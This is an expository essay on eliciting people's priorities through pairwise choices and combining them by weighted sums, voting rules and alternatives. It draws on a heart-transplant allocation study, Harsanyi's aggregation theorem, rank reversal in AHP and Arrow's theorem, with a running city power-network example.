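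I would not rely much on any one participant's weights in that study. Twenty choices are few for estimating seven weights, especially when some of the measures overlap. If some set of weights predicts all 20 choices correctly, maximum likelihood has no finite solution, because scaling those weights up always improves the fit. Participants also saw only predictions for ten applicants, not the seven measures, so the fitted weights may imply that they cared about a ratio they never noticed.

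People do not always give the same answer when shown the same pair again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 recruits, participants departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the pair. For three pairs that divided people, they did so 12% to 14% of the time, which is high for a measure that cannot exceed 50%. Accidental clicks don't explain this, because the software asked for confirmation and participants went back in under 2% of these trials.

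The probability models predict roughly this pattern, since close calls produce more reversals. But Boerstler and colleagues also found that models fitted to different sessions with the same person made significantly different predictions, so the person's way of deciding may itself have changed. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors in answering from preferences that depend on circumstances. A resident asked during a week of blackouts might sincerely give coverage more weight than they would in a quiet month. A model with fixed weights does not capture this change, even with noise added.

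### Choosing the next question

"A or B?" is a fairly good opening question for the city, because the answer rules out either a third or two thirds of the triangle. It would be better to ask about two hypothetical configurations that are the same except that one scores 0.2 more on cost saving and the other 0.2 more on coverage. The answer would show which of these two objectives has the larger weight, ruling out exactly half of the triangle either way.

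Adaptive methods choose each question based on the earlier answers. Marketing researchers developed the best-known one, the polyhedral method, in the early 2000s to learn what customers want from products. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes how it works. The software finds a central point in the region of weights that remain possible, then builds two profiles that a person with the weights at that point would like equally. Either answer cuts the region roughly in half. The software makes the cut across the region's longest direction, so that the remaining region doesn't become long and thin, and avoids pairs in which one profile is better on everything.

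The polyhedral method works well in practice, but nobody had proved how fast the region shrinks. Wei and colleagues first choose cuts at right angles to one another, then build the pair of profiles that produces each cut. Each round has one question for every weight that is free to vary. They prove that each round reduces the region's width by at least a constant factor, assuming the person always answers correctly.

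A question that splits the region evenly is often hard for the person, and people answer hard questions least reliably. Making the two profiles very different may not help. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) notes that people tend to be most confident when the two items are a moderate distance apart. A consultation could therefore do better with slightly less efficient questions that people can answer more reliably.

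If the aim is only to find the best option, the questions can stop much earlier. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) applies this idea to AHP, where comparing 15 options in every pair takes 105 judgments. The procedure updates the ranking after each answer, then asks for a comparison between the current leader and the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. It stops when the estimated probability of losing more than 5% by choosing the leader is low enough. In simulations, this reduced the number of questions after the opening set by 11% to 36%. The baseline was a capped number of questions rather than all 105 judgments, so the saving is smaller than it may sound.

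### Heart transplants: comparing results instead of patients

Zilberstein and colleagues, who criticised the lung exercise for asking about patients, instead asked participants to compare the yearly results of two hypothetical systems for allocating donor hearts in the United States. In one pair, system B gave 10.4 life years per donor heart, compared with 9.7 under A, and 692 fewer waiting-list deaths a year. But B also meant 95 fewer transplants within a year of listing and a lower transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

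A computer then works out which patients to prioritise to get the results people prefer. I find this approach convincing for trade-offs like distance against survival, where few people have any reason to care about the rule itself. It is less convincing when people object to the rule, because they cannot express through six averages that, for example, it is wrong to pass over a patient because of where they live.

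The procedure for choosing questions has two phases. In the cutting-plane phase, which lasts at most 30 questions, the software creates two profiles by starting at the centre of the remaining weights and moving both ways along the direction where the weights are most uncertain. It keeps the profiles a set distance apart where it can. Each answer rules out some of the remaining weights, with a small allowance for error. This phase usually narrows the weights quickly but can stall before reaching the desired accuracy.

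The second phase, called sieving, starts from a list of millions of hypothetical profiles. If all profiles have the same length as vectors, the one a person likes best points in the same direction as their weights, so finding that profile reveals the weights. The software draws a random sample from the list, asks enough questions to sort the sample, and deletes every profile that, given the sorted order, cannot beat its winner. It repeats this until few profiles remain. The cuts from the first phase remove many profiles at the start.

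If the answers contain no errors, the average number of questions this takes has a proven upper limit. In simulations of people with six objectives, the combined procedure typically took fewer questions than either phase alone. Another algorithm took about as few, but its weights were less accurate when the simulated answers contained errors.

The 26 people who completed the study each answered between 17 and 74 questions, averaging 39.8. The table gives their average weights, the standard deviation across participants, and the results of two simulated policies that the researchers compared afterwards.

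| Objective | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Present policy | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year of listing | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
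| Average distance a heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 miles | 731 miles |

The participants disagreed a lot. The standard deviation of the weights for patients who are biologically hard to match is larger than the mean, so a few people must have cared far more about this objective than most did. The mean doesn't show this disagreement, and whether to average people's weights at all is a separate decision.

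To check the weights, Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant ten more random questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly, or 80.0% when "too close to call" answers are excluded. Accuracy rises to 91.2% if a wrong prediction counts as right whenever the two profiles' scores are within 0.1. That tolerance is generous, since the two policies in the table differ by only 0.133 in total score. However, 100% was not achievable, because people do not always answer the same question the same way. Repeating some questions would have shown how much of the error came from this inconsistency and how much from the weights.

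#### Who took part

The researchers recruited the 26 participants through academic communities. Fourteen had doctorates, only one had no degree, and 15 lived in the American Northeast. The published demographics do not show whether any had needed a transplant or worked in transplantation. The study is good evidence that the method works with people comfortable with percentages, but its weights are not a reasonable basis for national policy.

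The researchers excluded another 22 people, 46% of everyone who began, because they did not finish. These people answered 8.3 questions on average before leaving, while the finishers went on to answer about 30 more. Some were probably busy, but others may have found the trade-offs confusing or offensive, and their priorities could differ from those of the people who stayed. For a city that wants to hear from residents of underserved districts, this is a bigger concern than very small errors in the weights.

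#### What the optimised policy gained

The researchers trained an allocation policy to maximise the average participant's score, using records from January to March 2019, and simulated it on records from the rest of that year. They compared it with an ideal allocation calculated by knowing in advance which donors and patients would arrive. The existing policy achieved 66% of the ideal score, and the optimised policy achieved 95%.

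Most of this gain does not depend on participants' specific answers. On the study's scales, the increase in life years accounts for about nine tenths of it. A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years reached 0.92 without using any elicited weights. The weights mainly helped the optimised policy raise the transplant rates of both disadvantaged groups above those under the simple policy.

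The ratios also depend on where the scales start. The study's scale for waiting-list survival runs from 50% to 100%. If it had started at 80%, with everyone's preferences unchanged, the present policy's ratio would have been about 0.47 and the optimised policy's 0.92. The order of the policies is more trustworthy than the ratios, but it still relies on predictions of how long patients would live, made with statistical models that the researchers fitted to records that include the test months.

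### Is a weighted sum good enough?

A weighted sum cannot represent thresholds, vetoes or diminishing returns. One alternative is to assume only that preferences are monotone, meaning that a higher score on any objective never makes an outcome worse. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that this assumption is too weak to be practical in general. Even for two people, finding the outcome that maximises their combined satisfaction can require a number of bits of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Each answer to a comparison carries less than two bits, so the number of questions can grow exponentially too.

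In the proof, each person has a secret list of acceptable profiles, each scoring on exactly half of the objectives. An outcome satisfies both people only if it is on both lists. A known theorem shows that finding out whether two arbitrary lists share an entry takes communication roughly proportional to the number of possible entries. With 20 objectives, there are 184,756 possible entries.

With six objectives there are only 20, so this result does not rule out richer models for hearts, let alone for the city's three objectives, but it does show that some structure is necessary as the number of objectives grows. Weighted sums have a lot of structure, and the minimum number of questions needed to fit them grows only in proportion to the number of objectives times the logarithm of the accuracy required. For six objectives and an error of 0.05, a rough count that ignores constant factors gives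 about 14 questions, compared with the 17 that the quickest participant in the heart study needed.

Zilberstein and colleagues used language models to test whether the weighted sum misses much. In principle, a language model could pick up a threshold or a veto that no set of weights can express. Thirteen participants took the option of explaining their choices in their own words. The researchers gave three language models these participants' answers and explanations and had the models predict the ten held-out answers. This is a narrower task than answering in a person's place from the start.

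The weighted sum predicted 82.3% of these answers correctly, and the language models on their own predicted 64.6% to 73.1%. The language models' best result was 79.2%, from GPT-6 Luna when the prompt also contained the person's fitted weights and the prediction based on them. A variant that relied on the weights whenever the two scores were far apart did no better.

Thirteen people answered ten questions each, so the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four of 130 answers. That is too few to establish that the weights predict better than the best language model. The result does suggest that the explanations contained no large amount of easily extracted information that the weights had missed. Two of the three models were small, so a stronger one might extract more.

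### When several sets of weights fit, or none do

After a few questions, many sets of weights usually remain possible. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call these the admissible weights. An analyst can keep them all, instead of picking one from the middle, and rank one option above another only if it scores higher under every admissible set. Otherwise the analyst leaves the pair undecided.

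For example, B, the regulator's first choice, still wins if each of the regulator's weights is off by up to 0.05. If the weights might be off by up to 0.10, C can overtake B, for instance with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The city would then know that it has to ask the regulator another question, which should be about B and C.

This approach would also have let the heart study keep the answers of participants who dropped out. Eight answers rule out many possible weights, even though they can't determine the weights precisely, so those participants would still have had some influence on the result.

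Pan and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset in which people had compared chatbot responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then overall. They first assumed almost nothing about the weights, so the rule decided only pairs in which one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. They then used up to four earlier comparisons from each of 80 raters to narrow that rater's weights, which decided 110 more pairs out of 4,847. The rater had a definite overall preference in 106 of these, and the rule got 16 of them wrong (15.1%), compared with 0.7% of the pairs decided without trade-offs.

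A conclusion can therefore hold under every admissible set of weights and still be wrong about the person's preferences, because admissibility assumes that the weighted sum is the right model and that the earlier answers were sound. Four answers provide only a weak test of these assumptions.

For two of the 80 raters, no set of weights fitted the answers, so the researchers recorded the conflict and returned to the rule that makes no trade-offs. When they used up to eight comparisons, the number of such raters rose to four, and the rule decided fewer additional pairs than it had with four comparisons. The fit for the remaining raters doesn't show that they think in weighted sums, because many had answered only one or two usable questions, and almost any pair of answers fits some set of weights.

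A person's ranking can be coherent even when no weights fit it. For example, a resident might rank the city's compromise, B, last because they think that the city should either save serious money or connect as many districts as possible, and that B does neither properly. No weights can produce this ranking. A mixture of three parts A to four parts C would match B on cost saving (0.5) and coverage (0.6) but score lower on resilience, so any weighted sum must put B at least level with the worse of A and C.

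An analyst who finds such a conflict can allow each answer a margin of error, as the heart study did, or assume that some share of the answers is wrong, as *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) does. A third option is a probability model, but it always returns some best-fitting weights, so the conflict appears only as a poor fit, which is easy to overlook. All three remedies suit someone who answered by mistake. They would produce weights that misstate the considered opinion of the resident who dislikes B, so it is better to repeat the conflicting questions first. If the answers stay the same, the analyst should record the ranking without fitting weights.

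A conflict that goes unnoticed is worse. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* gives examples, for choices between lotteries, in which an analyst who assumes the wrong model excludes the person's true preferences while every answer seems to fit. The same could happen in the city. Suppose the resident who ranks B last also prefers A to C, and is first asked to choose between A and B. They choose A. Under a weighted sum, anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer B to C, so an efficient adaptive method would stop there and record the ranking as A, B, C. It would never ask about B and C, which could have exposed the mistake. Asking a few extra questions whose answers the model already predicts is an easy way to guard against this.

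## Combining the parties' priorities by a weighted sum

The city now has three sets of objective weights and still no decision. The usual way to reach one is to add a second time. Each party's score for an option is already a weighted sum, and the joint score is a weighted sum of those scores:

joint score of option x = Σₖ gₖ ( Σⱼ wₖⱼ sⱼ(x) ).

Here sⱼ(x) is the option's score on objective j, wₖⱼ is party k's weight on that objective, and gₖ is party k's group weight. The group weights also sum to one. Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, use the same two layers of weights for engineering projects. They apply the weights to curves showing how desirable each party finds each level of performance, so one party can want more of something while another wants less.

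If the three parties have equal weight, A's joint score is (0.71 + 0.40 + 0.53)/3, or 0.547. B scores 0.593 and C scores 0.553, so B wins, although only the regulator ranks it first.

The city could also average the objective weights first. With the averaged weights of 0.367, 0.333 and 0.300, A scores 0.330 + 0.067 + 0.150, which is 0.547 again. The two methods give the same result because each party's total is a weighted sum of the same scores. If the residents cared more about the first districts to get power than about the last, their coverage scores would differ from the operators', and the city would have to calculate each party's total before averaging.

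### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The city could add the parties' scores, multiply them, or judge each option by its least satisfied party. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group has to add the scores if it accepts three premises about prospects, which are options with uncertain results.

1. Each member's preferences follow expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. Every outcome then has a number, its utility, and the member prefers the prospect with the higher average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability.
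2. The group's joint preferences follow the same theory.
3. If every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group. If at least one member prefers the first prospect and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first. This is the Pareto condition.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with positive weights. Harsanyi's original version used only the indifference part of the third premise, so the weights could be zero or negative.

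*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for two people that uses little more than coin tosses. The same proof works when the two parties are the operators and the residents. Each party has a utility of 1 for its best outcome and 0 for its worst, and (a, s) denotes an outcome worth a to the operators and s to the residents. Let U be the group's utility, with U(1, 1) = 1 and U(0, 0) = 0.

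Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives (a, s) and tails gives (0, 0), so the parties win or lose together. In the other, heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, s), so one party always wins while the other loses. The operators have an even chance of a in both tosses, and the residents have an even chance of s. Both parties are therefore indifferent, and so is the group. Because the group values a toss at the average of its two outcomes,

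U(a, s) = U(a, 0) + U(0, s).

Next, replace (a, 0) with a gamble that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise. The operators' expected utility is still a and the residents still get 0, so the group is indifferent again and U(a, 0) = a × U(1, 0). The same reasoning for the residents gives U(0, s) = s × U(0, 1). Therefore

U(a, s) = a × U(1, 0) + s × U(0, 1).

The operators' weight, U(1, 0), is the value the group places on giving the operators their best outcome and the residents their worst. The group must choose this value itself, because the theorem shows only that the group can then evaluate any outcome by adding the parties' weighted utilities.

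### Reasons to doubt the premises

Someone who cares about equality may prefer the toss in which the parties win or lose together. The Pareto condition rules out this preference because each party's own chances are the same in both tosses. The economist Amartya Sen, following Peter Diamond, criticized the second premise, arguing that a group may care about the fairness of a procedure as well as its outcomes. If only one of two equally deserving districts can get a new power line, many people would toss a coin. With equal weights and equal gains, Harsanyi's sum makes the coin toss no better than picking a district.

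*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies the theorem to AI agents that serve several people and points out that the premises also require everyone to agree on probabilities. Suppose a pilot project would raise the operators' utility by 1 and lower the residents' by 1 if demand for power falls, and do the opposite if demand rises. The operators are 80% sure that demand will fall, and the residents are 80% sure that it will rise. Each party expects to gain 0.6, so the Pareto condition favours the pilot. But whatever probability the city assigns to a fall in demand, the parties' expected changes add up to zero. Both parties support the pilot only because their forecasts differ, so the city should try to settle the forecast before counting their support.

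*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a decision-maker violates the Pareto condition only slightly, the resulting rule is still close to a weighted sum.

### Do the utilities measure welfare?

Harsanyi thought the theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), Sen objected that the theorem adds numbers inferred from choices between gambles, and that these numbers need not measure how well off anyone is.

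Sen's example has two people and two policies, x and y. An observer judges their welfare to be 10 and 0 under y, and 5 and 2 under x. Total welfare is higher under y, but the observer prefers x because it is more equal. This observer can still obey expected utility theory. When the observer chooses between gambles on whose position to occupy, the choices might imply utilities of 10 and 0 for the positions under y, and 7 and 4 for those under x. These utilities add up to 11 for x and 10 for y, which favours x. But the observer's concern for equality has already raised the numbers for x from 5 and 2 to 7 and 4, so they no longer measure welfare.

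The economist John Weymark turned this objection into a formal argument. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, summarises it as the claim that utilitarianism needs to measure how much better one prospect is than another, whereas expected utility theory is only ordinal, meaning that it just ranks them. For instance, a person's welfare could be the square of their utility on a scale from 0 to 1. They would make the same choices as if welfare equalled utility, but adding up people's utilities would then mean adding up the square roots of their welfare, which favours the worse off.

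Harsanyi replied that if policy always maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, refusing to call those utilities welfare is a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) also argues that utility differences are meaningful, because a person gains more utility by going from K to L than from M to N exactly when they prefer an even chance of L or M to an even chance of N or K. Arrow had already objected in 1951 that utilities inferred from gambles express only people's attitudes to gambling.

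Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Greaves argues that words such as "well-being" did not pick out one precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi could choose a scale and then ask whether utilitarianism is true on it. No fact about welfare shows that choice to be wrong. But Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem supports only a weighted sum of welfare, not equal weights for everyone. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2012) likewise calls the resulting rules "weighted utilitarian".

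A more basic problem is that nobody asked the city's parties about gambles. The residents score A at 0.40, B at 0.60 and C at 0.70. If these are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, the residents should be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of C and a one-third chance of A. If they would much rather have B, the scores are not such utilities, and Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to add them. The city could easily test this by asking each party one such question.

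### Putting the parties on one scale

Even genuine utilities have no natural unit. Harsanyi accepted that adding different people's utilities requires putting them in the same unit. Their zero points need not match, because moving one party's zero changes every option's total by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Harsanyi thought people compare units between people all the time, for example when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. He thought they do this by considering the other person's circumstances, along with the tastes, upbringing and experience that determine how much that person gets out of them. These estimates can be badly wrong, especially across cultures, but he denied that this makes them meaningless. The city needs comparisons about bills and power cuts, the sort of ordinary good and harm that Harsanyi considered easiest to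 compare.

The city's present scores don't show how much one party has at stake compared with another, because each party's weights sum to one regardless. Suppose the city concluded that 0.1 on the residents' scale matters three times as much as 0.1 on the other two parties' scales. It would multiply the residents' scores by three, which has the same effect as tripling their group weight. After the weights are rescaled to sum to one, C would beat B by 0.612 to 0.596. Group weights therefore combine a correction for differences in units with a judgment about how much influence each party should have. The city should record these separately so that people can tell whether a high weight reflects a greater need or a political decision.

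Relative utilitarianism avoids the judgement by rescaling each person's utilities so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1. Mori (2026) uses it as one of several test cases in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*. If the city applied it to the three configurations, B would score 0.74, C 0.50 and A 0.33. B's lead would be much larger, mainly because rescaling gives everyone the same range, so the regulator's small differences in utility between the configurations would count as much as the operators' large ones.

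*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that Harsanyi's theorem cannot establish equal weights unless the size of a utility difference already means something. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights by assuming that each person has an extreme alternative outside the menu that is comparable with everyone else's. For the city, this might be a week without electricity at home or at work. Someone would still have to judge that such a week is equally bad for each party, which is a more concrete version of the same kind of comparison.

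### Choosing the group weights

Different group weights can make any of the three configurations win.

| Group weights (operators, residents, regulator) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.547 | 0.593 | 0.553 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.612 | 0.584 | 0.488 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.488 | 0.596 | 0.612 |

If the other two parties split the remaining weight equally, A wins once the operators have more than half of the total, and C wins once the residents have just over 52%. B wins under slightly less than half of all possible weightings. Its win under equal weights is therefore fairly robust, but B would lose if the parties were weighted by headcount and the residents greatly outnumbered everyone else.

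Several ways of setting the weights are defensible. Equal weights suit parties that represent different kinds of interest, and weighting by headcount suits a decision that affects everyone in the same way. A party with more to lose can reasonably ask for more weight than its share of the population. The regulator is hard to weight on any of these principles because it acts partly on behalf of the same residents. If the city gives the regulator full weight for protecting them, the city counts some of their interests twice.

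The result under equal weights also depends on who draws up the list of parties. If the city listed the residents as three districts, there would be five parties, the residents would have 0.6 of the total weight, and C would win. The operators could likewise increase their weight by sending their engineers and accountants as separate parties.

Mori proves that this problem is hard to avoid for rules that use only each person's own preferences, without comparing utilities between people. With three or more outcomes, no such rule can treat all people alike, treat all outcomes alike, follow unanimous preferences and give a result that never depends on how people are grouped. Relative utilitarianism fails the last requirement. Suppose one person prefers x to y, a second is indifferent among all outcomes, and a third prefers y to x as strongly as the first prefers x to y. Adding their utilities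 directly gives a tie. But if the first two form a district, their joint preference is for x. Rescaling gives that preference full strength, and it counts for two people, so x wins.

If the city is willing to compare utilities between people, it can keep the result from depending on how residents are divided into districts. To do this, it would score each group by the unweighted average of its members' scores on a common scale, and weight each group by its share of all the people consulted. If the city prefers another basis for the weights, it can at least fix the list of parties before anyone knows their scores, give its reasons in writing, and publish how far the weights could move before another configuration wins.

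### A useless option can change the winner

Analysts often put different objectives on one scale by giving the worst option a 0 and the best a 1 on each objective. Suppose option P scores 10 on the first objective and 4 on the second, option Q scores 6 and 8, and the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. If P and Q are the only options, P's rescaled scores are 1 and 0, and Q's are 0 and 1, so P wins by 0.55 to 0.45.

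Another option, W, scores 0 on the first objective and 4 on the second. Nobody would choose it, because Q is better on both objectives, and P is better on the first and at least as good on the second.

| Option | Original scores | Total without W | Rescaled scores with W | Total with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 4 | 0.55 | 1, 0 | 0.55 |
| Q | 6, 8 | 0.45 | 0.6, 1 | 0.78 |
| W | 0, 4 | none | 0, 0 | 0 |

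Q now wins easily, although nothing about P or Q has changed. Adding W widens the range of the first objective from 4 points to 10, so each point is worth 0.055 instead of 0.1375. P's four-point advantage on that objective therefore shrinks from 0.55 to 0.22, while Q's advantage on the second objective is still worth 0.45. A supplier that wanted to sell Q could exploit this by also offering a product that has no chance of being chosen.

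The analytic hierarchy process has a similar fault when respondents use it to compare the options as well as the objectives. For each objective, it divides the options' values by their total, so adding an option reduces the share of every other option. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published the best-known example in 1983, which uses three equally important objectives.

| Option | Values on the three objectives | Total with three options | Total with the copy added |
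|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 9, 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Second | 9, 1, 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Third | 1, 1, 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of the second | 9, 1, 9 | none | 0.29 |

The second option leads at first, but adding an exact copy of it puts the first option ahead, which is called rank reversal. The copy cuts the second option's share of the first objective from 82% to 45%, while the first option's share of the second objective falls only from 82% to 75%.

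The remedy is to fix the ends of each scale before asking anyone for weights, and to ask again if the ends have to change. If both scales run from 0 to 10 and the respondents give weights of 0.55 and 0.45 for those ranges, P beats Q by 0.73 to 0.69 with or without W. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) followed this order in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, a study of how Ruhr University Bochum in Germany could supply its campus with carbon-free energy. They calculated the range of each measure across 691 possible energy systems before asking stakeholders for swing weights. The city's scales already run from 0 to 1 regardless of which configurations are on the list, so adding a fourth would not change the order of the other three. Under relative utilitarianism it could, because each party's scale would again depend on the options available.

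Wolfert (2026), in *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making*, argues that normalised weighted sums in general depend on measurement properties that preferences do not have. However, the rival method, as Özer and Wolfert present it, also ends by adding weighted, normalised preferences. The criticism is therefore more convincing as a warning about how analysts construct scales than as an argument against adding preferences.

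### One objective under two names

Suppose a consultant's list for the city contains both "cost saving" and "relief for the municipal budget", and every configuration scores the same on both. A careful respondent might split the original weight for cost saving between them. Someone who compares objectives in pairs probably would not, because budget relief matters as much as cost saving when each is compared with coverage. The operators' weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 would then become 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, each divided by 1.6 so that they sum to one. If all three parties' weights change in this way and the parties count equally, A scores 0.627, B 0.571 and C 0.473, so the duplicate objective has made A the winner.

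Duplicate criteria are harder to recognise in real cases. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) let stakeholders weight eight measures of fairness alongside predictive accuracy, and suggest that they negotiate the weights to counteract the developers' bias. The eight measures are every combination of three choices: whether to compare individuals or groups, whether to treat existing differences between groups as legitimate, and whether to look at all predictions or only those for qualified people. A stakeholder who weights all nine items equally gives accuracy one ninth of the total. They may want that, or they may have given fairness the other eight ninths only because the form lists it eight times.

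The remedy is to arrange the objectives in a hierarchy and ask for weights at the top first. A stakeholder would divide the weight between fairness and accuracy, then divide fairness's share among its eight measures, so adding measures could not increase fairness's total. It also helps to ask, for each pair of objectives, whether a person would still care about one if the other stayed fixed. In the Bochum study, one stakeholder gave no weight to a diverse energy supply because it could mean more kinds of equipment and therefore more staff. Staffing was already a separate objective.

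Two objectives can be correlated without counting the same concern twice. In Bochum, systems with low running costs also tended to be less exposed to volatile energy prices, but a university can reasonably care about both its average bill and the risk of a sudden increase.

### When a good score cannot make up for a bad one

A weighted sum of plain scores sets a constant exchange rate between objectives. For the residents, 0.1 of coverage is worth 0.3 of cost saving, however much of either they have and however resilient the network is. This assumption fails if people become less willing to give up an objective as it gets scarcer, or if the exchange rate between two objectives depends on a third. The second would happen if the residents saw little point in wider coverage on a network that fails in every storm.

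Bergup and colleagues tested whether real stakeholders accept the implications of adding up weighted scores. They interviewed 16 people from the university's management, staff and student body, the state agency that owns the buildings, energy companies, a climate group and academia, and used the interviews to define 11 measures. Twelve people returned for a second interview, two of them answering jointly, which gave 11 sets of preferences. The interviewers described hypothetical energy systems that had very different strengths but that an additive model would rate as equally good, and asked the stakeholders whether they agreed. The stakeholders "largely rejected" the model's implications.

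The researchers therefore replaced the sum with a weighted power mean,

V = ( Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ^γ )^(1/γ),

where vⱼ is the value of the system on measure j. If γ is 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum. Lower values make it harder for a high score to compensate for a low one, and the researchers chose 0.2. To see how much difference this makes, take two equally weighted objectives. An option that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5 under either formula. An option that scores 1 and 0 also gets 0.5 from the sum, but only 0.03 from the power mean.

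The city's ranking would stay the same under this change. With γ at 0.2 for every party and equal group weights, B scores 0.589, C 0.492 and A 0.490, so B's lead over the runner-up grows from 0.04 to about 0.10. A and C do worse because each scores 0.2 on one objective.

The study covered only 11 people at one university, so it can't show how common such preferences are. The interviews supported only a rough estimate of γ, which the researchers used as the baseline for everyone. The result is still a good reason to test the additive assumption before relying on it, since the test takes only a few questions. The result concerns how each stakeholder weighs their own objectives. The researchers compared the 11 rankings but did not add them together, and no energy system was in the top tenth for everyone.

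The power mean solves only part of the problem. It penalises very low scores, but for a single party it ranks options in the same order as a weighted sum of vⱼ^γ, so the rate at which it trades coverage for cost saving still cannot depend on resilience. If the residents' preferred trade-off does depend on resilience, it would be better to redefine the objective, for instance as the share of underserved districts whose supply would survive a storm.

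### Compromises that no weights can select

Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two objectives. If the first objective has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the options' totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so no choice of weights makes the third option win. Yet neither of the other two beats it on both objectives, and many people would choose it.

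The city came close to this situation. If it had scored only cost saving and coverage, B could never have won outright, because all three configurations would tie at 0.55 with equal weights, and either A or C would lead with any other weights. B can win only because the city also scored resilience, on which B does best.

The same arithmetic applies if the numbers are the operators' and the residents' utilities, so no group weights will select the option that both parties find tolerable. Harsanyi's premises imply that rejecting it is correct, because a coin toss between the two extremes gives each party an expected utility of 0.5, which both prefer to the 0.45 from the tolerable option. This argument is reasonable if the parties would agree to toss a coin and accept the result. It is much less persuasive for a network that will run for twenty years, because the losing party would get nothing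 from having had a fair chance at the start.

Before computing any weighted sums, an analyst can find the options that no weights would select by checking whether some mixture of the other options scores higher on every objective. The city should then show the compromise to the parties directly, before the formula excludes it. If the parties want a formula that can select the compromise, a power mean with γ = 0.2 selects (0.45, 0.45) whenever each objective has a weight of at least 0.15. A minimum requirement on each objective can also help, since any minimum above zero rules out both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

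## Voting rules, minimum requirements and other alternatives to the weighted sum

To add up the parties' scores, the city has to decide how much a point on the residents' scale is worth compared with a point on the operators'. Rankings avoid that decision, because "the residents prefer C to B" means the same thing whatever unit the residents score in. The city could ask each party only for a ranking and treat the choice as an election, but Arrow's theorem limits how well any such election can work.

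### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, gives a short new proof of the theorem. It concerns a finite number of parties who each rank three or more options without ties, and a rule that turns every possible set of rankings into one joint ranking. Arrow imposed two conditions on the rule:

- **Unanimity:** if every party ranks x above y, the joint ranking does too.
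- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the joint order of x and y depends only on how each party orders x and y, and not on where anyone puts z.

The only rules that meet both are dictatorships, in which the joint ranking always copies that of one particular party.

Majority comparison satisfies both conditions but does not always produce a ranking. The city would compare the options two at a time and place the one most parties prefer above the other. This works with the city's rankings, where B beats both A and C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. But if the residents disliked half measures and moved B from second place to last, A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, each by two to one. To get a ranking from this majority cycle, the city would have to overrule one of the three majorities. If it used the parties' views on other options to decide which, it would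 violate independence.

Bonifacio's proof applies to any rule that satisfies independence and gives no single party control of the result. Under such a rule, one can rearrange the parties' rankings step by step, without changing the joint ranking, until every party ranks one option above another but the joint ranking puts them in the opposite order.

Majority voting avoids cycles when preferences have enough structure. The city's configurations lie on a line from the cheapest, A, to the one with the widest coverage, C, and no party ranks the middle one last. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority comparisons cannot cycle when an odd number of voters have preferences of this kind, and that the median voter's favourite wins. Here the median voter is the regulator. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranks language models by majority, treating each benchmark metric as a voter. It also relies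 on structural assumptions, which it argues many realistic cases satisfy.

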